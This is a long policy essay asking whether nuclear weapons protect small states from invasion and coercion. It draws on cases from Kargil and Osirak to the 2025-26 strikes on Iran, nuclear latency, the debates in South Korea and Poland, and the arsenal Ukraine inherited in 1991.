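In 1973 Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal, take a strip of land on the other side and stop. Fear of Israel's nuclear weapons could explain such a limited plan, but so could the short range of the anti-aircraft missiles that protected Egypt's army. Either way, Israel's weapons had not deterred an attack on occupied land, which Waltz considered hard to protect with nuclear deterrence.

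Argentina's military rulers did not expect Britain to fight for the Falklands, let alone use nuclear weapons. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in about ten weeks without using nuclear weapons. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that a state that launched a nuclear strike on a much weaker enemy would lose more in reputation and allies than it could gain on the battlefield, and that weaker states know this.

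These cases fit a wider pattern. In *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, an appendix to his book *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) finds that wars between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one usually happen when the non-nuclear state is much weaker in conventional forces. He argues that this is because a weak state cannot threaten its opponent's survival, so it runs little risk of provoking a nuclear strike.

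A small nuclear state, by contrast, would face a stronger main rival whose invasion could destroy it. By Avey's logic, that rival would have more reason to fear nuclear retaliation than Argentina did in 1982. The Falklands and similar cases may therefore understate how well nuclear weapons would protect a small state from conquest. They are less informative about a rival that has its own nuclear weapons and can threaten to answer any nuclear strike with a larger one.

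Ukraine has gone further than most attackers by taking part of a nuclear power's internationally recognised homeland. Its troops entered the Kursk region in August 2024 and at one point held around 1,000 square kilometres. Russia took until the following spring to drive nearly all of them out, with help from North Korean soldiers. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but it was in no danger of losing the war because of Kursk and could respond with conventional forces. A small state that had lost the same area might have been much closer to collapse.

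In June 2025 Ukraine also attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Its agents hid drones in trucks near air bases as far away as the Chinese border and launched them over Russia's mobile phone network. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports Ukrainian estimates that the drones destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. According to the essay, Russia had long said a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. The raid showed that Russia would tolerate more than it had suggested, but it did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, because most of its long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines.

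Iran's missile attacks on Israel are a less clear failure of deterrence. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, about 200 missiles that October and hundreds more in June 2025. The June attacks killed about 30 people. Israel's nuclear weapons did not prevent these attacks, but Iran was responding to Israeli attacks each time, and the June exchange began with a large Israeli air campaign. It is harder to deter an enemy from retaliating than from starting a war. Israel also had good missile defences and a far better air force, so its leaders never had to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons.

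### India and Pakistan

Pakistan is the best test of whether nuclear weapons protect a small state from invasion. India is stronger, shares a long border with it, and invaded before Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Indian troops advanced towards Lahore in 1965 and captured Dhaka, then the main city of East Pakistan, in 1971. India has not launched a comparable invasion since, although it has had several occasions for one.

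One of these was the Kargil War of 1999. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India used its air force to help retake them, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people. The war shows that having nuclear weapons does not always deter a weaker nuclear-armed neighbour from seizing a little territory.

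Researchers disagree about why India held back. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, thinks nuclear deterrence best explains why there was no full-scale war. Bailo and Goldsmith report that two prominent specialists drew opposite conclusions. Kapur relied on India's army chief, who said political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Ganguly argued that foreign opinion could not have restrained an angry country with an election approaching, so fear of nuclear war must have been the main cause. He acknowledged no public statement proved this. The army chief's account is more direct evidence than Ganguly's inference, but officials have reasons not to admit that an enemy's weapons deterred them.

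Pakistan's motives are equally uncertain. Many writers think the new weapons made its generals bolder, but War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects this interpretation of Kargil. It also describes Panda and Narang's middle position that the weapons made Pakistan pursue its existing aims more vigorously for a while, without achieving more. Elsewhere, Narang argues that Pakistan's posture may be the best available for deterrence but has led to more frequent and intense crises. This agrees with Bailo and Goldsmith's estimate, so Pakistan may have gained protection from invasion but also become involved in more fighting.

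India has become more willing to strike inside Pakistan since 1999, when it stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2019, it bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, it attacked much more widely, firing missiles at what it called militant bases, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan retaliated, and both sides then attacked each other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

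The exchange shows that even a posture designed to stop conventional attacks leaves room for quite large ones. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, concludes from the conflicts of 2025 that nuclear weapons now encourage the sustained use of limited force, because each side trusts the other to avoid total war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) is more cautious about what an attacker can achieve this way, because it is harder to win while keeping force below the level that would provoke nuclear use. Pakistan's posture restricts an attacker further. India could damage air bases in May 2025, but an armoured advance on Lahore would have been far riskier.

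The rivalry between India and Pakistan is the only one in which a much stronger neighbour invaded repeatedly before the weaker side had nuclear weapons and stopped after it got them. For a small state that fears invasion, this case deserves more weight than the thousands of pairs of states without nuclear weapons in the statistical studies. It does not prove that nuclear weapons prevented another Indian invasion, because India may have little wish to occupy a country of about 250 million people, and American pressure helped end several of the crises.

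### Resisting threats and making them

A state can also lose territory or influence by giving in to a threat, without a war. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) examines which states prevailed in crises between 1945 and 2000. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against unarmed ones, and those crises were shorter than crises between two unarmed states. The advantage was smaller or absent when both sides had nuclear weapons.

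Avey's count suggests a weaker advantage for nuclear-armed states. About 90 percent of military disputes between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one ended in a draw. In disputes that did not become wars, the nuclear-armed side won 41 and the non-nuclear side won 20. Avey warns that the numbers are small and that victory is hard to classify. Neither study can easily separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of the other advantages that states such as the United States have in a crisis.

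Nuclear weapons have not always protected their holders from coercion. In 1962 the United States made the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from Cuba, although Washington also promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. China's position in 1969 was closer to that of a small state. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island that year, five years after China's first nuclear test. Moscow then hinted at nuclear strikes, and China eventually agreed to talks. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count the second of two Soviet threats as a success. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, two leading sceptics about nuclear coercion, also accept it as a success but call it "feeble". China agreed to negotiate but gave up no territory, so its arsenal, though vulnerable, may still have limited what Moscow could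 demand.

In 2013 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty without changing how Kroenig had coded the data, and the result was no longer statistically significant. They found more consistent support for having an arsenal that can survive an attack, though they consider this conclusion tentative because nuclear crises are so rare. It favours small states, which could never match a great power's numbers but might be able to hide their own weapons.

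Using nuclear weapons to extract concessions appears to be harder. Strategists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make another state do something it otherwise would not, such as give up land. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states and found them no more effective than threats by states without nuclear weapons. They argue that the states making such threats rarely have vital interests at stake, can usually act with conventional forces, and would face a huge backlash for using nuclear weapons. They also point out in the *Standoffs* chapter of their 2017 book that governments have rarely made an explicit nuclear threat when demanding something.

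Downes and Glaser object that most of those 50 threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state combined a demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. Three succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the threat over Cuba, and the second Soviet threat to China. With so few cases, the 30 percent success rate is a very rough estimate, and the choice of which cases to include can change it a lot.

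Downes and Glaser also explain why neither the size of an arsenal nor the importance of the issue usually predicts who will win a crisis. A government that expects to lose tends to back down early, so the crises that escalate to nuclear threats involve two determined opponents. The nuclear balance matters more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, because the target has had no chance to take the balance into account.

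Downes and Glaser expect states to make such threats mainly when they have a lot at stake, cannot get what they want with conventional forces, and have a nuclear advantage. A small state facing a nuclear-armed great power could meet the first two conditions but not the third.

Even large nuclear arsenals have recently done little to force opponents to give in. Azodi observes in *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* that American nuclear weapons gave Washington remarkably little leverage in its two recent wars with Iran. Russia has the world's largest usable stockpile and has often alluded to it, but has not forced Ukraine to surrender. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, considers it an important success of the Western response that Ukraine remains unconquered and that nobody has used nuclear weapons. Russia's arsenal has been more useful for defence, since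 fear of nuclear war is one of the main reasons NATO governments have not sent troops to fight. A small state with nuclear weapons could hope for a similar benefit, but threatening to use them would be unlikely to win back territory it had already lost.

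## The danger of building a bomb, and the option of stopping short

Pakistan may be safer from invasion with nuclear weapons than it was without them, but another weak state would first have to get through the years it takes to build them. During those years it can suffer sanctions and air strikes but has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. More than a dozen others had programmes with a military side but stopped before building a bomb.

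### Why weak states rarely get the chance

Waltz wrote in 2003 that nobody had stopped a determined country from getting nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years. In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Debs and Monteiro think this is wrong, and that it doesn't explain why so few weak states have nuclear weapons, which are supposed to be the weapons of the weak. They explain this mainly by what a state's enemies and allies do while it is still building them.

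A state needs a reason and an opportunity to build the bomb. It has a reason if the extra security is worth more than the programme costs. Debs and Monteiro think this is true only of states facing a serious threat. Brazil had learned to make bomb material by the 1980s, but it had no dangerous enemy and never built a weapon.

A state's opportunity to build a bomb depends largely on its rivals. A rival can launch a preventive attack, a strike meant to stop another state from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Before attacking, the rival weighs what it would lose in the attack against what it would lose by letting the programme finish. A weak state is vulnerable because a bomb would transform its position, which gives the rival a lot to lose by waiting, and because the weak state's forces can do little to harm an attacker.

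A protector can deter an attack on a state that is building a bomb by making the attack more harmful to the attacker. But a completely reliable protector also removes the reason to build one. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect weak states to get the bomb mainly when they have an ally that keeps enemies away for now but that they do not trust to keep doing so. They put Pakistan in the 1980s in this group because it had some American protection but doubted that the protection would last.

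A short formula captures most of this. Let D be what the rival would lose if the state got the bomb, C the cost of attacking, and A the extra cost that a protector would add. Bombing often only delays a programme, so it helps to add a term, d, for the share of the loss that an attack would prevent. The rival attacks when

d × D > C + A

Suppose the rival's loss, D, is 10, the cost of attacking, C, is 3, and the state has no protector. An attack that prevents 80 percent of the loss is worth 8 to the rival, so it attacks. If a protector raises the cost by 6, to 9, the rival holds back. It also holds back if the state has hidden and scattered its sites so well that an attack would prevent only 20 percent of the loss. Debs and Monteiro doubt that a state can rely on secrecy, because no government in this position has ever surprised its enemies with a finished bomb.

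Debs and Monteiro's main evidence is that no state has ever acquired nuclear weapons while being both weaker than its enemies and without a great power to protect it. They also argue that the effect of threats of attack is mostly hidden, because governments that expect to be bombed give up early. This makes the theory hard to test, since a government that stops out of fear can look just like one that has lost interest or run out of money. The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes the slow progress of many programmes since 1970 to bad management. Debs and Monteiro reply that bad management can explain why a programme takes so long, but not why a government abandons it. A slow programme also gives enemies more time to attack, so the two explanations are compatible.

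### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq had no great power committed to its defence and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little in return. The reactor was subject to international inspection, as were a good number of the programmes Fuhrmann studied in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Admitting inspectors therefore does not reliably protect a state whose enemies distrust it.

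Defenders of the raid say it kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it turned a drifting programme into a focused, secret one that relied on enriching uranium instead of on the reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb. If she is right, the raid removed one route to the bomb but made Iraq more determined to find another, so d was smaller than Israel hoped.

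Coalition bombing and UN inspectors ended Iraq's nuclear programme after 1991. Iraq therefore fits Debs and Monteiro's pattern, but only imperfectly, because the coalition went to war over the invasion of Kuwait. If Saddam had not invaded, he might have built a bomb.

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Debs and Monteiro consider such mistakes a natural result of great military superiority. A strong state that expects to lose little by attacking may do so on doubtful evidence. A weak state may therefore have to stop its programme and also convince its enemies that it has stopped.

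On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert that American intelligence had identified as a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, concluded in 2011 that it very likely had been one. The Syrian government did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild.

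Much of Syria's nuclear programme seems to have depended on the one building Israel bombed, so a single raid could remove most of the threat. Syria's missiles and chemical weapons did not deter Israel. Israel also made it easier for Syria not to retaliate by refusing to acknowledge the raid for more than ten years. President George W. Bush had seen similar intelligence and declined to bomb the site. The two governments could decide differently because a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States.

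### North Korea

North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the claim that weak states cannot get the bomb. In 1994 the United States came close to war with North Korea over its reactor at Yongbyon. The two countries then agreed to freeze the North's nuclear programme, but the agreement collapsed within a decade. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Nobody attacked it during those years, although it was much weaker than the United States and South Korea.

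Debs and Monteiro attribute this to the terrible damage North Korea could still do with conventional weapons. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and thousands of North Korean guns and rockets are close enough to threaten the city or its surroundings. A quick raid on Yongbyon could have started a war that killed a great many South Koreans. North Korea would likely have lost that war, but it could still have made C very large.

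China's alliance with North Korea is another possible explanation. China fought for North Korea in the Korean War and has had a defence treaty with it since 1961, so American planners had to consider how China might respond. Debs and Monteiro call China an unreliable ally and think the threat to Seoul was enough to deter an attack without it. But an early outline of their book listed North Korea with Iraq and Iran, while the 2016 manuscript put it among states with loose allies. Only ten states have ever built the bomb, so reclassifying one or two of them could weaken the pattern.

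American distraction may also have helped. North Korea left the NPT as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and few in Washington wanted a second war. The timing was lucky, but North Korea could already discourage an attack before it had a nuclear weapon, because it could threaten Seoul and had a treaty with China. A state without an enemy city within range or a great-power neighbour cannot easily do the same. North Korea's success also raises doubts about how badly it needed the bomb, since the deterrents that protected the programme could also protect the country.

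### Iran

Iran took a slower route, building enrichment plants over two decades while remaining in the NPT and denying that it wanted a weapon. Sanctions still helped shrink its economy by 20 percent between 2011 and 2015, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Between United States and Iran*. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent for fifteen years in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

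That figure is the share of uranium-235, the type a bomb needs. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, there are only two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, so most of the work of reaching 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, is already done. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium before the attacks of June 2025. That could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, though Iran would still have to design and build them.

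Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The timing fits Debs and Monteiro's theory. In 2024 Israel had badly damaged both Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had threatened Israeli cities on Iran's behalf. Attacking Iran had become less risky for Israel, no great power was committed to defending Iran, and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was growing. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

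The bombing also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. Instead, Iran approved a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 26, 2025* (2025). In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

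The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) notes that they called the attack "pre-emptive". Strategists usually reserve that word for a strike against an enemy that is about to attack, and call a strike against a future capability preventive. The second war is less clear evidence about preventive attack than the first, because its stated aims included changing the government. The Arms Control Association found that the military campaign focused little on the remaining nuclear sites in the first four weeks. Neither attacker had struck Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz.

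Iran responded by attacking targets in Gulf states and closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. By November 2026 the Pentagon put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion, and fuel prices had risen around the world. Iran could clearly make an attack expensive, but a threat deters only if the attacker believes it beforehand. The American and Israeli governments apparently expected the war to cost less or thought it was worth it.

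On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States promised to end all sanctions. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that each side agreed not to attack the other, and that fighting resumed two weeks later. The negotiators restored the ceasefire, but it collapsed in July.

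Iran said in November that inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until the war ended for good, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that it restore access (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, that its leader had not authorised talks, and that Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged plants, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to move towards a bomb.

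The political scientist Robert Kelly (2025) argues in *My latest for Foreign Policy* that Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for Western assurances, lost the benefits when the United States left the deal, and now probably wishes it had built a bomb, as North Korea did. But unlike North Korea, Iran had no target as exposed as Seoul to threaten and no ally like China, so a faster programme might only have brought the bombing forward.

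The attacks may still lead Iran to build the bomb they were meant to prevent. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the NPT in November. Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) reports similar calls from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said that bombing cannot destroy everything Iran knows. Iran is strong evidence that a weak state without a protector risks being attacked before it gets a bomb, but it is too early to know whether the attacks succeeded.

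### Nuclear latency

A state can try to get some of the benefits of a bomb without building one, by having the materials, industry and skills to build one fairly quickly. This is called nuclear latency, and Japan is the standard example. It can enrich uranium, and it owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel, nearly 9 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so the stock in Japan could supply about a thousand. Japan would still need to design a warhead and adapt missiles to carry it, and estimates of how long that would take range from months to years.

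Latency can deter an enemy who fears that pressure will push the latent state into building weapons, or that a long war will give it time to build them and retaliate. The enemy may also be unsure how close the state already is to having a bomb. These deterrents are weaker than a finished arsenal. A threat to build a bomb by next year would do little to deter an invader who could capture the factories and laboratories within weeks.

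Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* is the most thorough study of whether latency works. He finds that it strengthens deterrence and gives a state more influence, but that it can also trigger conflict and arms races. In one chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), he tested whether a state's first becoming latent changed its number of deadly military disputes and international crises, how close other governments' foreign policy preferences were to its own, and where the United States stationed troops. Studying the change within a country avoids some of the problems of comparing Japan with states that could never build a reactor, but not all of them, because governments may invest in nuclear technology just as their wealth or alliances are changing.

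According to SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk for a US defence research programme, Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence requires a state to have sensitive technology, such as plants that can enrich uranium to weapons grade, and to keep showing restraint. Its enemies have a reason to strike first if it appears to be racing for a bomb, and little to fear if it appears certain never to build one. Latent deterrence therefore works best for a government that could build a bomb, has not started, and would plausibly do so if somebody threatened its survival.

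Iran had the technology to build a bomb, but its enemies did not trust it to stop short, because it had kept sites secret and enriched uranium to a level with almost no civilian use. Japan allows inspections and can explain its plutonium as part of a long-standing but troubled plan to recycle nuclear fuel. Its restraint may not be what keeps it safe, though, because it also has an American security guarantee and American troops on its soil. Debs and Monteiro think that guarantee explains why Japan never wanted a bomb. A state without such a protector may be attacked for being close to a bomb long before its ability to build one deters anyone.

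### The debates in South Korea and Poland

Dalton (2026) describes how some officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw again see merit in "friendly" proliferation, in which American allies build their own bombs. He warns that the idea, once a thought experiment, is becoming more serious.

Support is strongest among the South Korean public. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research group in Seoul, about 76 percent favoured a South Korean nuclear weapon. Farago uses South Korea as an example of how the public in a democracy may support building one. South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders are more doubtful. Only 34 percent were in favour in a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research group. They probably gave more thought to the consequences. South Korea gets about 30 percent of its electricity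 from reactors that run on imported uranium, and suppliers could stop selling it uranium if it broke the NPT.

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew worse. Three months later the United States promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict this kind of bargain. They argue that threats of abandonment work on weak allies, as they did on Taiwan, while an ally that could defend itself alone needs a stronger promise of protection. South Korea had also explored building a bomb in the 1970s, when it doubted American support, and dropped the idea after Washington renewed its commitment.

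South Korea has since moved towards latency. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing of nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. Some South Korean advocates of a bomb cite Ukraine, but Yoon's argument was about North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons and can increasingly threaten American cities. South Korea therefore faces a question similar to the one France faced in the 1950s, which was whether the United States would risk its own cities for an ally.

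Polish leaders refer to Ukraine more directly. On 7 March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons, and pointed out that Russia had invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up its arsenal. He said later that day that Poland would be safer with its own nuclear weapons, but that the road to them would be very long. Tusk was also discussing protection by French nuclear weapons, and that month President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that Poland should work towards a nuclear capability while respecting international rules, citing Russia's aggression.

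Poland is much further from a bomb than South Korea. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plants and does not expect its first nuclear power station until the second half of the 2030s. A Polish weapons programme would therefore take many years, during which only Poland's NATO allies could deter an attack by its much stronger neighbour. Most of those allies would oppose the programme. American or French weapons could protect Poland much sooner, but a foreign president would decide whether to use them.

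## What Ukraine inherited in 1991 and what it could have used

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had thousands of finished nuclear weapons on its territory, along with factories that had built much of the Soviet missile force. It seemed to have skipped the long and dangerous building stage that Poland would face. But Moscow kept the power to launch the weapons, and Ukraine lacked several things it would have needed to keep them working.

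### The inventory

Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its soil at the end of 1991, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum in the Journal of Cold War Studies on Budjeryn's history of the disarmament. More than half were tactical weapons, which are short-range and intended for use on or near a battlefield. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) puts their number at about 2,500, while *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) gives 2,883, a figure from a Ukrainian presidential statement. All the tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992.

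About 1,900 strategic warheads remained, for use on three kinds of system.

| System | Number | Warheads | Where it was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 missiles | 130 | 780 | Russia |
| SS-24 missiles | 46 | 460 | Ukraine |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | About 670 | Russia |

The bomber figure comes from *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993) by Bruce Blair, a Brookings specialist in how governments control nuclear weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn list 1,068 cruise missiles for the bombers, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1,900 warheads. All 176 ballistic missiles were in silos, some near Pervomaisk in the south and the rest near Khmelnytskyi in the west. Soviet designers had intended them for targets in the United States.

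### Ownership, custody and control

Popular accounts often say that Ukraine "had" these weapons, which can mean at least four things.

| | Who held it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Ukraine claimed it, Russia rejected the claim and the United States avoided the question | Never settled |
| Physical custody of the strategic warheads | Ukrainian military personnel | From 1992 until the last warhead left in June 1996 |
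| Power to block a launch | Ukraine's president, through an arrangement with one general | From 1992 |
| Power to order a launch | Moscow | Throughout |

Ukraine's parliament claimed all Soviet property on its territory in September 1991. In December 1992 the foreign ministry argued that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had all inherited a right to be nuclear states, though it repeated that Ukraine intended to disarm. Russian officials replied that the NPT did not allow such a claim. American diplomats found the dispute fruitless and dealt with it piece by piece. Pifer recalls that they accepted Ukraine's right to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads and treated the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian. Ukraine could not fire the arsenal, but it later gave some of the missiles and bombers to Russia in return for debt relief, and the Americans did not object.

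The power to order a launch never left Moscow. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics formed a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States, and put the strategic weapons under its joint command. The leaders of the four republics with these weapons were to decide together on their use, over a special telephone line. But only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, could authorise a launch. Yeltsin allegedly also signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency. The joint command ended in June 1993, and Russia returned to a purely national system much like the Soviet one, as De Andreis and Calogero (1995) describe in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*.

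Ukraine's first president, Leonid Kravchuk, was more concerned with stopping a launch than with ordering one. He worried that Russia might fire missiles from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. He wanted a "blocking button", but in April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. By September, Kravchuk had settled for a spoken code that he shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it.

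Budjeryn writes in her book that Kravchuk had only a "procedural veto", which depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. In the 2025 forum, Pifer recalls Ukrainian officials telling American diplomats that no missile would leave Ukraine unless Kravchuk also ordered the launch, which sounded stronger. Budjeryn replies that both descriptions refer to the same spoken code. Kravchuk never had the briefcase that activated the launch system, so he could withhold his consent to a launch but could not start one.

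The veto was useful because it might have kept Russia from dragging Ukraine into a nuclear war. De Andreis and Calogero note that the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could also have obstructed a launch by cruder means, such as parking a truck on top of a silo. But the ability to block a launch could not deter a Russian attack on Ukraine, because Ukraine could not launch the missiles itself.

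Pifer also corrected Budjeryn on custody of the warheads. She had written that Ukraine held the warhead stores at its missile and bomber bases, while the Russian defence ministry kept the three central storage sites. State Department officials had once believed much the same. But in the autumn of 1993, Ukrainian officials told them that only Ukrainian personnel ran the storage sites, and retired Russian officers confirmed this to Pifer in 2008 and 2019. The Russians said they had trusted the Ukrainians because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces. Budjeryn accepts the correction. She has since read a memoir in which General Mykola Filatov, a former missile division commander in Ukraine, says that the central sites passed to the Ukrainian armed forces in 1992.

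Budjeryn thinks physical custody strengthens her argument that Ukraine had a real choice, but did not much change the advantages and disadvantages its leaders had to weigh. Both points seem right. Soldiers who guard a warhead can refuse to hand it over, which gave other states a reason to compensate Ukraine for its consent, but guarding a warhead is not enough to let them use it.

It is less clear whom these soldiers obeyed. In April 1992 Kravchuk declared "administrative control" over the strategic forces, which covered nearly everything except command of the weapons. Ukrainian officials told the Americans that all military personnel in Ukraine, except those in Russia's Black Sea Fleet, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine that year. Budjeryn dates the senior missile commanders' oaths to February 1994, and Pifer says he does not know how to explain the difference. De Andreis and Calogero date the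 missile army commander's oath to 21 January 1994 and report that about two-thirds of the personnel working with nuclear weapons had taken the oath. If the later dates are correct, Kravchuk's veto depended for more than a year on a general who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine.

### The tactical weapons

The tactical weapons may have been easier to use without Moscow's permission. Budjeryn writes in her book that they all had electronic locks that required a code. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian specialist in nuclear policy, doubts this in the forum. She cites General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate in charge of nuclear weapons from 1992 to 1997. He said that Russia's own nuclear forces did not all have such locks until 1993. Sinovets infers that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably lacked them, or at least that Russian officials could not be sure whether they had them.

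Her evidence is indirect, because Maslin was not responsible for the tactical weapons in Ukraine at the time. But her claim, if true, would help explain why Russia hurried to remove them. When Kravchuk suspended the transfers in February 1992, amid disputes over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, Russian officials warned that the remaining weapons might "be destroyed at their current locations". Budjeryn concedes that the question of the locks is open but doubts that the answer would have changed Ukraine's decision. Ukraine would still have had to maintain the weapons and eventually replace them.

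If Sinovets is right, the weapons best suited to a quick deterrent against Russia were the first to leave Ukraine. They were gone within five months of the Soviet Union's collapse, when Ukraine had barely begun to organise an army. The way the transfers resumed also shows how little authority the government had. In their 2017 paper, Sinovets and Budjeryn date the resumption to an agreement between Kravchuk and Yeltsin in April. In the forum, Sinovets says that the Ukrainian defence ministry, then under strong Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the consent of civilian leaders.

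### What a lasting deterrent would have required

To turn the strategic weapons into a deterrent, Ukraine would first have needed the ability to launch them. Blair wrote in 1993 that Ukraine might be able to gain this ability and retarget the weapons within "several months" if Russia did nothing to stop it, but he thought Russia might well use force. Other estimates from the time range from 6 to 18 months. Blair later judged that the initial cost of assembling a force from the inherited weapons would be "relatively small", though maintaining the force was the greater difficulty.

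The missiles Ukraine had would have been poorly suited to its likely targets. The SS-24s were the better ones to keep, since they were newer and a Ukrainian factory had built them. But they had a minimum range of about 2,700 kilometres, so they could not hit Moscow or anywhere else in European Russia. The SS-19s could probably reach Moscow from western Ukraine, but they were Russian-built, burned a highly toxic liquid fuel and were due to reach the end of their service life in 1998. Ukrainian firms had made guidance systems for the SS-19, but those for the SS-24 came from Russia, so Ukraine could not make either missile complete with its guidance system.

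The SS-24s' threat to Siberia might still have been enough for Waltz, because his list of cities that no Soviet aim was worth losing included Novosibirsk, about 3,600 kilometres from Pervomaisk. But De Andreis and Calogero think Ukraine probably could not have retargeted any of the ballistic missiles without satellite mapping data, which it did not have.

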